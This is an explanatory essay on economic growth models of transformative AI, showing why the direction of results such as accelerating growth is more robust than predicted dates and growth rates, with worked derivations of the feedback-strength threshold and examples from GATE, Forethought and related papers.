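# Robust directions and uncertain magnitudes in economic models of transformative AI

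## What the models are and what kinds of conclusion they give

Economic models of transformative AI are sets of equations that describe how an economy might grow once machines can do most or all of the work people do now. They belong to growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain why output rises over decades, and they add an account of how AI improves and which tasks it takes over. In many of the models, automation on this scale raises growth, and under stated conditions growth keeps accelerating. But the projected growth rates and dates differ many times over between models, and even between two runs of the same model.

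### Inputs, parameters and structure

A growth model calculates an economy's output, usually the value of everything it produces in a year, from inputs such as workers, machinery, land and computer chips. The equations linking inputs to output make up the model's structure. They specify the variables and how they affect one another. The equations also contain parameters, which are numbers the modeller supplies from outside the model, such as how easily AI labour replaces human labour. Once the modeller has chosen these, a computer calculates the economy's path year by year.

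One prominent example is GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes it in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms. These raise "effective compute", the computing power available to AI, adjusted for improvements in software. More effective compute lets AI take over a larger share of the economy's tasks and lets more digital workers run on the tasks it already does. Output rises, and part of it is reinvested, so the cycle repeats.

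Users of GATE can change parameters such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding production quickly and the amount of computing power that full automation requires. However, changing these parameters does not add factors that the equations leave out. For example, GATE does not model robots separately. In its launch announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledges that the model assumes software alone can replace a person at any task, when in practice many tasks would need extra equipment.

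AI can contribute to its own improvement by doing the research and by helping to pay for it. In the simplest version of the research loop, from Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. In the funding loop, more capable systems raise output, and higher output buys more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models both loops and notes that the funding loop can start long before national output rises, since a single AI firm can spend its growing revenue on chips.

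GATE includes only the feedback loop in which a richer economy pays for more research. Research enters its equations as a sum of money, so AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), written by two people who worked on GATE, points out that AI software therefore cannot improve rapidly in the model while the rest of the economy grows at ordinary rates, although some AI researchers expect this to happen.

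### Growth rates and harder ideas

A growth rate is the yearly increase in a quantity as a share of its current level. An economy that produces 100 units and adds 3 in a year grows at 3%. If it later produces 200 units and adds 4 in a year, its growth rate has fallen to 2%, even though the increase is larger.

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. For the future of growth, the important elasticity links the technology an economy already has to the amount of new technology its researchers add each year. Existing technology helps them, because they have better tools, and it hinders them, because earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Suppose the number of researchers is constant, technology starts at a level of 1, and it grows at first by 10% a year. Three values of the elasticity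 then give these growth rates:

| Level of technology | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 10% | 40% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold rise in technology doubles the yearly addition to it (the square root of 4 is 2). The growth rate halves, because the addition is twice as large but the base is four times as large. With an elasticity of 1.5, the addition rises eightfold and the growth rate doubles.

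When the elasticity is below 1, diminishing returns make ideas harder to find, and growth fades unless research effort keeps expanding. Historical evidence suggests that the elasticity is below 1. Trammell and Korinek (2020) observe in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that the number of researchers has grown dramatically over the past few centuries, while productivity growth has stayed roughly constant and has recently declined. If the elasticity had been 1 or more, productivity growth should have accelerated as the number of researchers grew.

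Semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, builds on this pattern. Growth is "endogenous" because it comes from research inside the model, and only "semi-endogenous" because a constant number of researchers cannot sustain it, so the population that supplies them has to keep growing. AI could loosen that limit, since AI systems that do research can multiply much faster than people. Most of the models discussed here start from this theory and differ in what AI can replace.

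### Five kinds of conclusion

Some conclusions are about direction, meaning whether something goes up or down. In the September 2025 revision of their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise the growth rate and cut workers' share of income, and they call this result robust. The size of the acceleration remains open because it depends critically, they write, on how well machines substitute for labour and on fixed factors such as natural resources.

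Some conclusions concern the type of growth path, meaning whether growth fades, holds steady or keeps accelerating. In the model from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes faster than exponential if the combined strength of the research loop and the paying loop overcomes diminishing returns.

Other conclusions rank influences. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress alone: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These percentages are judgements, and a reader could lower all of them by twenty points without changing the order.

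The models' numerical conclusions are about dates and sizes. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years. When GATE launched, Epoch AI reported that growth during the period of automation would be 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or roughly 6% to 60%.

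Direction, path type and ranking are qualitative conclusions, while dates and sizes are magnitudes, but qualitative conclusions can also depend on numbers. For example, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback in AI research is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which is a claim about the type of path. They calculate that this would require a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9%. If the actual increase is 15% or more, their conclusion is wrong. Two of these researchers, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

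### Faster growth, accelerating growth and infinite growth

In public debate, people often use the same names for four different outcomes. The mildest is a one-off rise in the growth rate, which then stays at the higher level, as happened when the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek give an example of a small rise. On a common estimate of the returns to research, technology grows in the long run at a third of the rate of population growth, and automating research alone would raise this to a half. If the population grows by 1.2% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%.

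Sustained acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising as technology advances, even without growth in outside inputs such as the number of human researchers. The right-hand column of the table above shows this pattern. An economy whose growth accelerates today may still run into a bottleneck later, because elasticities can change as the economy grows.

An even more extreme conclusion is infinite output in finite time. Trammell and Korinek give an example with an elasticity of 2. Technology takes one period to double, and because its growth rate doubles too, the next doubling takes half a period and the one after that a quarter. The sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, so technology doubles infinitely many times before time 2. They note that basic physics rules this out for a real economy, but they take seriously a path that resembles the mathematical one for a while, until growth runs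 into a limit such as land or energy.

The growth rate of AI capability can rise without limit while capability stays finite at every date. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that this happens if the yearly addition to capability is proportional to its current level times the logarithm of that level. He also points out that each turn of the loop takes time, perhaps months to build a new system. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, a finite period cannot hold the infinitely many turns that a singularity requires. Ord thinks that when a model has a singularity, something the equations omit must take over before that date.

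The remaining outcome, explosive growth, is the easiest to misread, because it sounds like a type of path but is a claim about magnitude. Economists who write about AI, including Potlogea and Ho, commonly use the term for growth in world output above 30% a year. Nothing in the equations changes at 30%, so an economy growing at 31% behaves much like one growing at 29%. An elasticity of 1, by contrast, is a real boundary, because growth fades on one side of it and accelerates on the other.

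Growth can pass the 30% line without continuing to accelerate. As Trammell and Korinek describe it, growth in Robin Hanson's 2001 model of an economy with robot workers jumps from 4.3% a year to 45% once robots become cheaper than people. In their simplified version of the model, growth then stays at its new rate. Growth that does accelerate without end may reach 30% only after technology has improved enormously. In the economy from the table, if output grows at the same rate as technology and the elasticity is 1.1, growth accelerates without end but doesn't reach 30% until technology has improved about 59,000-fold. With an elasticity of 1.5, a ninefold improvement is enough.

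The choice of cut-off also affects whether GATE's results count as explosive growth. Potlogea and Ho report that, with default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, but passing 30% growth takes 50–70% of tasks. With a cut-off of 20%, the same runs would count as explosive much earlier. Some writers, such as Davidson and colleagues, use no cut-off. They use "explosive" to mean faster than exponential, which describes the path of growth, so the word means something different in their paper than in one on GATE. "Recursive self-improvement" is also used in several senses. METR found people using it for any feedback from AI to AI research, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for fully autonomous improvement.

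### Conditional forecasts

Any conclusion from a model is a conditional forecast of what would happen if the structure were right and the parameters had the values the modeller chose. To make an unconditional forecast of what will happen, someone must also judge how likely those assumptions are and allow for everything the equations leave out. GATE's default settings give growth of 23% a year in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider it "extremely unlikely" that this will turn out to be correct. Their judgement doesn't contradict the model's result, because it is an unconditional forecast and the 23% is a conditional one.

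In its documentation for GATE, Epoch AI tells users to read all of the model's results as conditional, not as the organisation's own forecasts. It recommends the model for studying the broad qualitative dynamics of AI automation, provided that AI improves solely through more physical computing power and better algorithms. It calls the quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable". Epoch AI also warns that the program that searches for the best investment plan can go wrong for some parameter values, and suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

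The model's builders are reasonably cautious about its numbers, but their confidence in its dynamics needs more support. Epoch AI itself said at the launch that it was still working to understand how robust the findings were. The qualitative results also come from a model that leaves out robots. If assumptions like that one can make a growth rate unreliable, there needs to be an argument for why they wouldn't also change the direction. Anyone relying on the direction also needs a way to check it for a particular model and conclusion without waiting decades to see what the economy does.

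## The condition that decides whether growth keeps accelerating

Economists rarely know the exact equations of an economy, so they have long looked for ways to predict the direction of a change without knowing its size. In his 1940 doctoral thesis, Paul Samuelson wrote that an economist who knew nothing about the shape of supply and demand could be mocked as a parrot taught to say "supply and demand". The thesis grew into a book that was a core graduate textbook for decades (Backhouse, 2015, *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*). In *How Foundations Came to Be*, Samuelson (1998) described the book's main theme as how and why one can predict "with qualitative certainty the direction of change" after a price rises.

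This approach is appealing because people often know the direction of an effect much better than its size. An economist can be sure that shoppers buy less of a good when its price rises without knowing whether a 10% rise cuts sales by 2% or by 20%. Lady (1983) makes the same point about equations in *The Structure of Qualitatively Determinate Relationships*: the sign of a relationship may have better evidence behind it than any particular formula. The usefulness of this approach for AI models depends on how much can be concluded from signs alone.

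### When all the effects push one way

*The Mathematical Bases for Qualitative Reasoning* (Iwasaki, Kalagnanam and Simon, 1990) proves that if buyers want less of a good at a higher price and sellers offer more, a sales tax reduces the quantity sold and raises the price buyers pay by less than the tax. The proof requires no other information about the supply and demand curves.

Straight-line curves make the reason easy to see. Suppose the price that buyers will pay falls by *a* for each extra unit sold, and the price that sellers need rises by *b*. A tax of *t* per unit then has these effects:

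- The price rises by t × a/(a + b).
- The quantity falls by t/(a + b).

Since *a* and *b* are both positive, a/(a + b) always lies between 0 and 1. With a tax of 6, slopes of *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 give a price rise of 4 and a fall in quantity of 2. Slopes of *a* = 1 and *b* = 5 give a price rise of 1 and a fall in quantity of 1. The sizes depend on the slopes, but the price rises and the quantity falls for any pair of positive slopes.

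In the 1990s, the economist Paul Milgrom and several co-authors extended this kind of reasoning well beyond straight lines. *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Shannon and Milgrom, 1994) gives the exact condition under which the best choice always moves the same way as a parameter. Roughly, the condition holds when raising the parameter makes it more worthwhile to choose more of something. For example, if better AI makes every extra chip more valuable to a firm, the firm's best number of chips doesn't fall as AI improves. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) shows that much weaker conditions are enough for comparing only two particular cases.

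This work also helps separate the assumptions that a direction depends on from those that only simplify the algebra. In *Comparing Optima*, Milgrom (1994) shows that many directions derived with a simple description of an investment's benefits, such as a straight line, also hold for far more complicated ones. Milgrom and Roberts (1994) offer a formal way to find which assumptions are critical when comparing equilibria. The conclusion about the sales tax, for example, does not depend on supply curves being straight, so it still holds when they bend. Finding a good that people buy more of as its price rises would undermine it.

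### When effects oppose each other

Now suppose the good becomes more popular just as the tax arrives, so buyers will pay *d* more for any quantity. The price rises by (a × t + b × d)/(a + b), which is always positive because the tax and the extra demand both raise the price. The quantity changes by (d − t)/(a + b). The extra demand raises the quantity and the tax lowers it, so it rises only if *d* is larger than *t*.

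The model therefore gives one direction without any information about magnitudes. The direction of the quantity does depend on magnitudes, but only on whether *d* exceeds *t*. An economist who knows that it does can tell which way the quantity moves without knowing the slopes, which affect only how far it moves.

Opposed effects are common in models of whole economies, where most variables affect each other. Thayer Watkins notes that economists can seldom establish the signs of effects in macroeconomics, because it usually lacks the explicit maximising choice that makes signs easy to find elsewhere. Brouwer and Nijkamp (1986), in *Sign-Solvability Analysis with Qualitative and Quantitative Information*, tried to establish signs for a 1950 model of the United States economy with just six main variables. In that model, higher national income raises wages, wages raise consumption, and consumption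 raises income again. But higher wages also cut profits, which reduces spending. Because these feedback loops had different signs, signs alone couldn't determine how the model behaved.

Brouwer and Nijkamp then added loose numerical limits, assuming that private wages make up between none and all of national income and that the shares of wages and profits spent are below one. These limits settled the direction of all but three of the effects that the variables in one period have on those in the next. A model may therefore need some numbers to give a direction, but not precise ones.

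Feedback also raises the question of whether an effect dies away. Suppose an increase of 1 in some quantity feeds back to cause a further increase of *k*, then *k*², and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total settles at 2, and if *k* is 0.9, it settles at 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Samuelson often assumed that the economy was stable, arguing that unstable positions don't last long enough for economists to see them often. He called the link between stability and the direction of an effect the correspondence principle. Someone modelling AI takeoff can't assume stability, because they are trying to find out whether the feedback dies away or compounds.

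### Deriving the condition

Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on two opposed effects. The growth rate of technology is the yearly addition to technology divided by its existing level, and better technology can raise both. The growth rate can therefore rise or fall even if every feedback loop is positive.

Feedback strength, written F, is the percentage by which the yearly addition rises when technology improves by 1%, counting every feedback loop and keeping outside inputs fixed. It is the same elasticity as in the earlier table, extended to include the loops through AI. Call the level of technology A. If F is constant, the equation for the yearly addition is:

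yearly addition = θ × A^F

The symbol θ (theta) stands for everything that stays fixed, such as the number of human researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = θ × A^(F − 1)

The next step is to see how g changes over time. When technology improves by 1%, the top of the fraction rises by F% and the bottom by 1%, so the growth rate changes by about (F − 1)%. Technology improves at a rate of g per year. The growth rate therefore changes at a proportional rate of (F − 1) × g per year, and multiplying by g turns this into an absolute change:

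dg/dt = (F − 1) × g²

The left-hand side is the speed at which the growth rate changes. On the right, g² is positive as long as technology is improving at all, so the direction depends only on whether F is above or below 1. If growth starts at 10% a year, the equation gives these paths:

| Year | F = 0.5 | F = 1 | F = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 15 | 5.7% | 10% | 40% |
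| 19 | 5.1% | 10% | 200% |

As in the earlier table, growth fades when F is below 1, holds steady when F is exactly 1 and accelerates when F is above 1. The middle case is a knife-edge, because any slight change in F makes growth either fade or accelerate. The values in the right-hand column become infinite in year 20, a singularity of the kind described earlier.

Changing θ changes the speed of each path but not its type. Doubling θ doubles the growth rate at every level of technology, so each path runs twice as fast. With F at 1.5, growth would then start at 20% and reach 40% after five years. With F at 0.5, it would also start at 20% but fall to 10% after ten years. The starting level of technology has a similar effect, because it sets the initial growth rate and does not appear in F.

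Fast growth today is therefore poor evidence of acceleration. An economy with F at 0.5 that starts at 20% a year would grow faster than one with F at 1.5 that starts at 2% for 45 years. By then, growth would have fallen to 3.6% in the first economy and risen to 3.6% in the second.

### Adding up the loops in AI research

The theoretical work is then to find F for a model with several loops. Cunningham and colleagues do this for AI by drawing the model as a set of arrows, each with an elasticity. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same AI capability with half as much training compute.

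Better algorithms can speed up algorithmic progress through two loops. In the direct loop, which exists even without AI, past discoveries affect later ones. The core loop runs through AI's contribution to research.

To find the strength of a loop, multiply the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 2% more capable, and that each 1% of extra capability speeds up algorithmic discovery by 0.3%. Then 1% better algorithms speed up discovery by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6% through the core loop. Both loops act at once, so their strengths add. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.5, then:

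F = 0.5 + (2 × 0.3) = 1.1

These invented numbers illustrate how AI could matter. With human researchers alone, F would be 0.5 and growth would fade, but the core loop lifts F just above 1.

Adding a positive loop raises F, whatever the magnitudes, as long as it doesn't weaken the other loops. But whether F ends up above 1 depends on the magnitudes. A model can therefore strongly support the claim that automating research raises growth, while giving much weaker support to the claim that growth will then accelerate without outside help.

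Full automation doesn't guarantee that growth will keep accelerating. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, because ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines improve. In their framework, full automation isn't strictly necessary for acceleration either, since a feedback loop that still includes humans can be strong enough.

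### The three-factor version

Measuring how much AI capability speeds up discovery in one step is difficult, so Cunningham and colleagues split it in two. More capable AI adds to total research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the chips used for experiments. More research effort then produces faster discovery. With these extra links, F is above 1 if:

direct loop + (effort to discovery × capability to effort × algorithms to capability) > 1

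Each phrase in the brackets is an elasticity. Subtract the direct loop from both sides and divide by what remains on the right, which is positive as long as the direct loop is below 1. The condition becomes a product of three factors:

[effort to discovery ÷ (1 − direct loop)] × [capability to effort] × [algorithms to capability] > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the first factor the return to research. In the example above, suppose that 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.6%, and 1% more research effort speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The return to research is then 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the product of the three factors is 1 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

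The product is 1.2 and F is 1.1. They always fall on the same side of 1 because F − 1 = (product − 1) × (1 − direct loop), which here is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Either number is enough to identify the type of path, but the equation for the speed uses F.

The longer version has the advantage that the return to research can be estimated from history. When algorithmic progress is steady, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Progress is steady when extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In Trammell and Korinek's example, where technology grows a third as fast as the population, the return to research is a third.

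This shortcut is exact only while growth is steady, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect growth to stay steady if AI begins to improve itself quickly. It also assumes that AI research effort builds on existing algorithms in the same way as human effort did. If it doesn't, we can infer little about automated research from the historical record of human research.

The link from capability to research effort is the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using companies' spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. For example, if 20% of the budget pays for running AI researchers, then 1% more of them adds 0.2% to research effort. The calculation also requires an estimate of how many extra AI researchers a 1% gain in capability is worth. There is almost no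 public data on what companies spend on running AI for research.

### Why the capability index doesn't matter, and where units still do

AI capability has no natural unit, so a researcher could measure it by test scores, the length of tasks that AI can complete, or some statistical mixture of benchmarks. Although the condition contains two elasticities involving capability, the choice of index cancels out.

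Suppose someone replaces the capability index in the example with its square. A 1% improvement in algorithms then raises the index by 4% instead of 2%. But a 1% rise in the squared index represents half as much real improvement, so it adds 0.3% to research effort instead of 0.6%. The product of the two effects is 1.2 with either index (2 × 0.6 or 4 × 0.3).

Iwasaki and colleagues prove more generally that, in a feedback loop between two variables, the product of the effects around the loop stays the same under any smooth rescaling that keeps larger values larger. The threshold reported earlier, a 15% gain in research productivity for each index point, does depend on the scale of the index. If the points were half as large, the threshold would be about 7.5%, but the rough estimate of the actual gain would also halve, from 9% to 4.5%, and would still be below the threshold.

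The cancellation applies only to the links in the middle of a loop, so other quantities won't necessarily accelerate when algorithmic efficiency does. If we measured technology by the logarithm of A, for example, growth in A at a steady rate would appear as equal yearly increases, and the measured growth rate would fall. Algorithmic efficiency has a definite meaning because it measures the computing power saved, but the growth rate of "capability" depends more on what one chooses to measure.

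Cunningham and colleagues handle this by adding a term, the superelasticity, for any change in the link from algorithms to capability. Suppose F is 1.1 and each 1% improvement in algorithms weakens this link by 0.2%. The growth of capability then depends on 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, capability growth would slow even though algorithmic progress would accelerate.

This matters most when the capabilities that help AI research differ from those that help the rest of the economy, because the feedback loop needs only the research capabilities. AI might, for instance, become far better than people at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, while a shortage of data holds it back in other practical work. F would then be above 1 for algorithms without a matching acceleration in economic output, so a conclusion about sustained acceleration has to specify what is accelerating.

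### Hardware and economic loops

So far the number of chips has been fixed. With the funding loop, some of the revenue from better AI buys more chips and data. These build up over time, as algorithms do, so the model no longer has a single level of technology.

Modellers then need a table of elasticities showing how strongly each accumulating input speeds up the growth of every other one. Davidson and colleagues derived the general rule that growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue replaces F as the single number that measures how strongly the whole set of loops amplifies itself.

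For their own model, Cunningham and colleagues turn the rule into a sum of three channels, provided that neither the direct algorithmic loop nor the training channel is self-sustaining alone:

- The software channel is the three-factor product from above.
- The training channel consists of the extra chips and data that higher output buys for training AI.
- The research channel consists of the extra chips that higher output buys for running experiments and AI researchers.

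If the three channels contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates, although no channel could sustain acceleration alone. This calculation assumes that a 1% increase in output adds 1% to the yearly supply of new chips and data. Both economic channels depend on how much improvements in AI raise output, and both fall to zero if those improvements don't raise output at all.

Forethought reaches a similar condition using r, the number of times output doubles when the total input to date doubles. Suppose that 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of that output goes back in as 2 new units of input, so input grows by 1%. Once there are 400 units of input, growing by 1% takes 4 new units, so output has to reach 40. If output rises above 40, r is greater than 1 and growth speeds up.

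When AI does all the research and better software raises research effort one for one, r equals the return to research and is above 1 whenever F is. Forethought estimates r separately for software, chip technology and chip production. The probabilities in the earlier section come from how far each estimate is from 1.

For software, estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Past efficiency gains imply an r of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. Forethought adjusts these estimates upwards because better software also gives AI new abilities, and downwards because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. It concludes that r is around 1, possibly slightly higher, and gives this loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself.

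The figure for chip technology starts at about 5. Forethought cuts it to 3, assuming that human thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to chip research, then doubles it because better chips make AI more capable as well as more numerous. It lowers the result to about 4 because the easier discoveries come first, and lowers it further because some experts think current chip designs are nearing physical limits. Each of these steps is a rough judgement, but an estimate of 4 could be three times too high without changing the conclusion, while an error of 20% could reverse the conclusion for software. Forethought puts the chance for chip technology at about 65%.

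The estimate for chip production is about 80%, and the argument for it is more theoretical. If robots can build chip factories and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. That puts r at 1 without any improvement in robot technology, and any improvement raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower r below 1, although Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

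Forethought adds the values of r when loops work together, which makes acceleration more likely. It gives software and chip technology combined about a 75% chance of acceleration, and all three loops about 90%. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be strong enough alone would be 82.5% for the pair and 96.5% for all three. Forethought's lower figures fit its warning that the loops share weaknesses. For example, all of them would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. The percentages leave out regulation and other human limits on the pace of change, so Forethought considers the overall likelihood lower.

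None of these conditions accounts for delays. A software improvement can spread to every chip at once, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower, so a model's total could exceed 1 mainly because of loops that take a long time to have any effect.

### F can change as technology improves

The equation dg/dt = (F − 1) × g² holds even if F is changing, as long as one uses the current value of F. The simpler formula for g and the table of growth paths apply only if F stays constant.

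Suppose F is 1.5 until technology has improved fourfold, then drops to 0.5. Growth rises from 10% to 20%, then falls back to 10% by the time technology has improved sixteenfold. Someone who measured F before the drop would correctly find that growth was accelerating, but would be wrong to expect the acceleration to continue.

F may also rise, because each gain in capability adds more to research effort as companies spend more of their research budgets on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So feedback could soon become strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, even though they find that it is currently too weak.

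F can fall because some improvements have a ceiling. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most become twice as efficient. F can also fall because AI may improve only part of a process. If training a system requires two equally expensive kinds of computation, and AI can make only one of them cheaper, a 1% improvement in that one initially raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once it has become nine times cheaper, it makes up only a tenth of the total cost, and another 1% improvement raises overall efficiency by only 0.1%. The core loop is then a fifth as strong, all else equal, and overall efficiency can never more than double, however good AI becomes at this part.

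Forethought expects any accelerating process to follow an S-shaped curve for reasons like these, and its own example of past acceleration, world population, illustrates this. The population was about 200 million two thousand years ago. It took about 1,100 years to double, and the following doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Larger populations produced more food and more ideas, which supported still larger populations. But population growth peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1% a year, whereas extending the earlier pattern from 2000 would have predicted another doubling in less than 40 years. As people became richer they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to as many extra people.

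## Why dates and growth rates vary widely when the direction does not

World population growth slowed because the feedback behind it weakened. Dates are hard to predict even when F stays constant and everyone agrees that it is above 1. The growth equation from the previous section, dg/dt = (F − 1) × g², explains why.

### Solving the growth equation

The equation is easiest to solve for 1/g. When technology grows at 3% a year, 1/g is about 33 years, which is how long it would take to add as much technology as already exists if the yearly addition never rose. The equation implies that this waiting time shrinks by F − 1 years every year:

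1/g = 1/g₀ − (F − 1) × t

Here g₀ is the growth rate at the start and t is the number of years since then. Turning both sides upside down gives the growth rate:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (F − 1) × g₀ × t)

Growth becomes infinite when the waiting time has shrunk to nothing, after T years:

T = 1 / ((F − 1) × g₀)

Starting from 3% growth, three values of F give these paths:

| F | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Growth after 30 years | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until the singularity (T) |
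|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 300 | 333 |
| 1.5 | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 60 | 67 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 7.5% | 30% | 30 | 33 |

Growth accelerates in every row. With F at 2, the waiting time falls by a year each year and reaches zero after 33 years. With F at 1.1, it falls by only a tenth of a year each year, so reaching zero takes ten times as long. An economist who knew only that F was between 1.1 and 2 could be certain that growth would accelerate without knowing whether it would pass 30% in 30 years or in 300. The first decade of data wouldn't help much, because ordinary booms and recessions could hide the difference between 3.1% and 4.3% growth.

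The date also depends on whether a model raises the growth rate in steps or continuously. *Financial bubbles* (2014) gives the example of a population whose growth rate starts at 2% and doubles whenever the population doubles, so F is 2. In the example, growth stays at 2% until the population has doubled and then jumps to 4%, and the population becomes infinite after 69.3 years. The formula above gives 50 years because it lets growth rise continuously.

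### Small errors in the exponent

The level of technology follows from the growth rate. If it starts at A₀, then:

A(t) = A₀ × (1 − t/T)^(−1/(F − 1))

F appears both in the exponent and inside T. After 30 years, technology has improved 2.6-fold, 3.3-fold and 10-fold in the three rows of the table.

Small errors in F matter more as technology improves, because the growth rate at any level of technology is g₀ × (A/A₀)^(F − 1). If an estimate of F is 0.1 too high, the error has no effect at first, but the predicted growth rate is twice the true rate after technology improves a thousandfold, four times after a millionfold improvement, and ten times after a ten-billionfold improvement. AI software models often cover improvements this large, and modeling them requires a far more precise estimate of F than modeling an ordinary economy over the same number of years.

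The dates are most unstable just above the threshold. T depends on F − 1, so when F is close to 1, a small percentage error in F produces a large percentage error in F − 1. Raising F from 1.05 to 1.10 halves T from 667 years to 333, while raising it from 2.00 to 2.05 shortens T by less than two years. An error in the starting growth rate matters less, because a rate that is 10% too high makes T about 9% too short whatever the value of F.

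### Why the average date can be infinite

Suppose someone thinks that F is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, and that growth starts at 3%. The median of T is then 67 years, and there is an 80% chance that T is between 37 and 333 years, but its mean is infinite.

Values of F between 1.1 and 2 have 90% of the probability and contribute about 77 years to the average. Values between 1.01 and 1.1 have 9% of the probability, but their dates are about ten times as far away, so they also contribute about 77 years. Values between 1.001 and 1.01 add the same amount again, as does each range ten times closer to 1, so the average is infinite.

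A computer simulation can hide this problem, because the average of a finite number of runs is always finite. With 1,000 random values of F, the average date would typically be almost 300 years away. With a million values, it would be more than 500 years away, because a larger sample is more likely to include values very close to 1. The median date, with half the runs earlier and half later, would be about 67 years away in both cases.

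Modellers should therefore report quantiles, such as the dates by which 10%, 50% and 90% of runs reach a singularity. Quantiles also work when F may be below 1 and some runs have no singularity, because "never" counts as later than any date. If 30% of runs never reach a singularity, the median is still a date, while the 90% quantile is "never".

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, then simulated alternative histories. Output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one of 20 histories but was still finite in 5000 CE in others. Yet the probability that output would never become infinite was only 1 in 100 million. In simulations starting in 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

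That range is narrow because it covers only random shocks and errors in the fitted parameters. As Roodman notes, it leaves out the possibility that the model's structure is wrong, and growth since 1990 has been slower than the model would have predicted from earlier history. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Johansen and Sornette, gives a similar date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and economic output. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues projected, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968, so a precise date is not evidence that the direction will last.

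### How limits change the size of a surge

According to *Financial bubbles*, economists automatically discard models that contain a singularity. Modellers can remove the singularity by adding a limit to the equation for the yearly addition to technology, with K as the highest level that technology can reach:

yearly addition = θ × A^F × (1 − A/K)

When technology is at 1% of the ceiling, the new term reduces the yearly addition by only 1%, and it doesn't become important until much later. Suppose F is 1.5, growth starts at 3%, and the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level. Growth accelerates for about 66 years, peaks at 115% a year and then fades. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, growth peaks less than a year later, but at about 1,150% a year. In this example, the ceiling determines the size of the surge but hardly affects its timing or early direction.

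A ceiling can still reverse the direction if it is close enough, and how close it must be depends on F. Acceleration ends when technology reaches a third of the ceiling if F is 1.5, an eleventh if F is 1.1, and about a hundredth if F is 1.01, so even a distant ceiling can matter when F is near the threshold.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks it particularly likely that each turn of the feedback loop takes some minimum time. A turn can take decades if it requires a new technology for making chips, months if it requires a better way of training models, and seconds if an AI system only rewrites the software around itself. In a scenario Ord finds plausible, each turn improves AI by the same percentage. Automation shortens the turns, so growth accelerates at first. Once the turns can't get any shorter, growth holds steady at a high rate, then slows as AI nears a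 ceiling.

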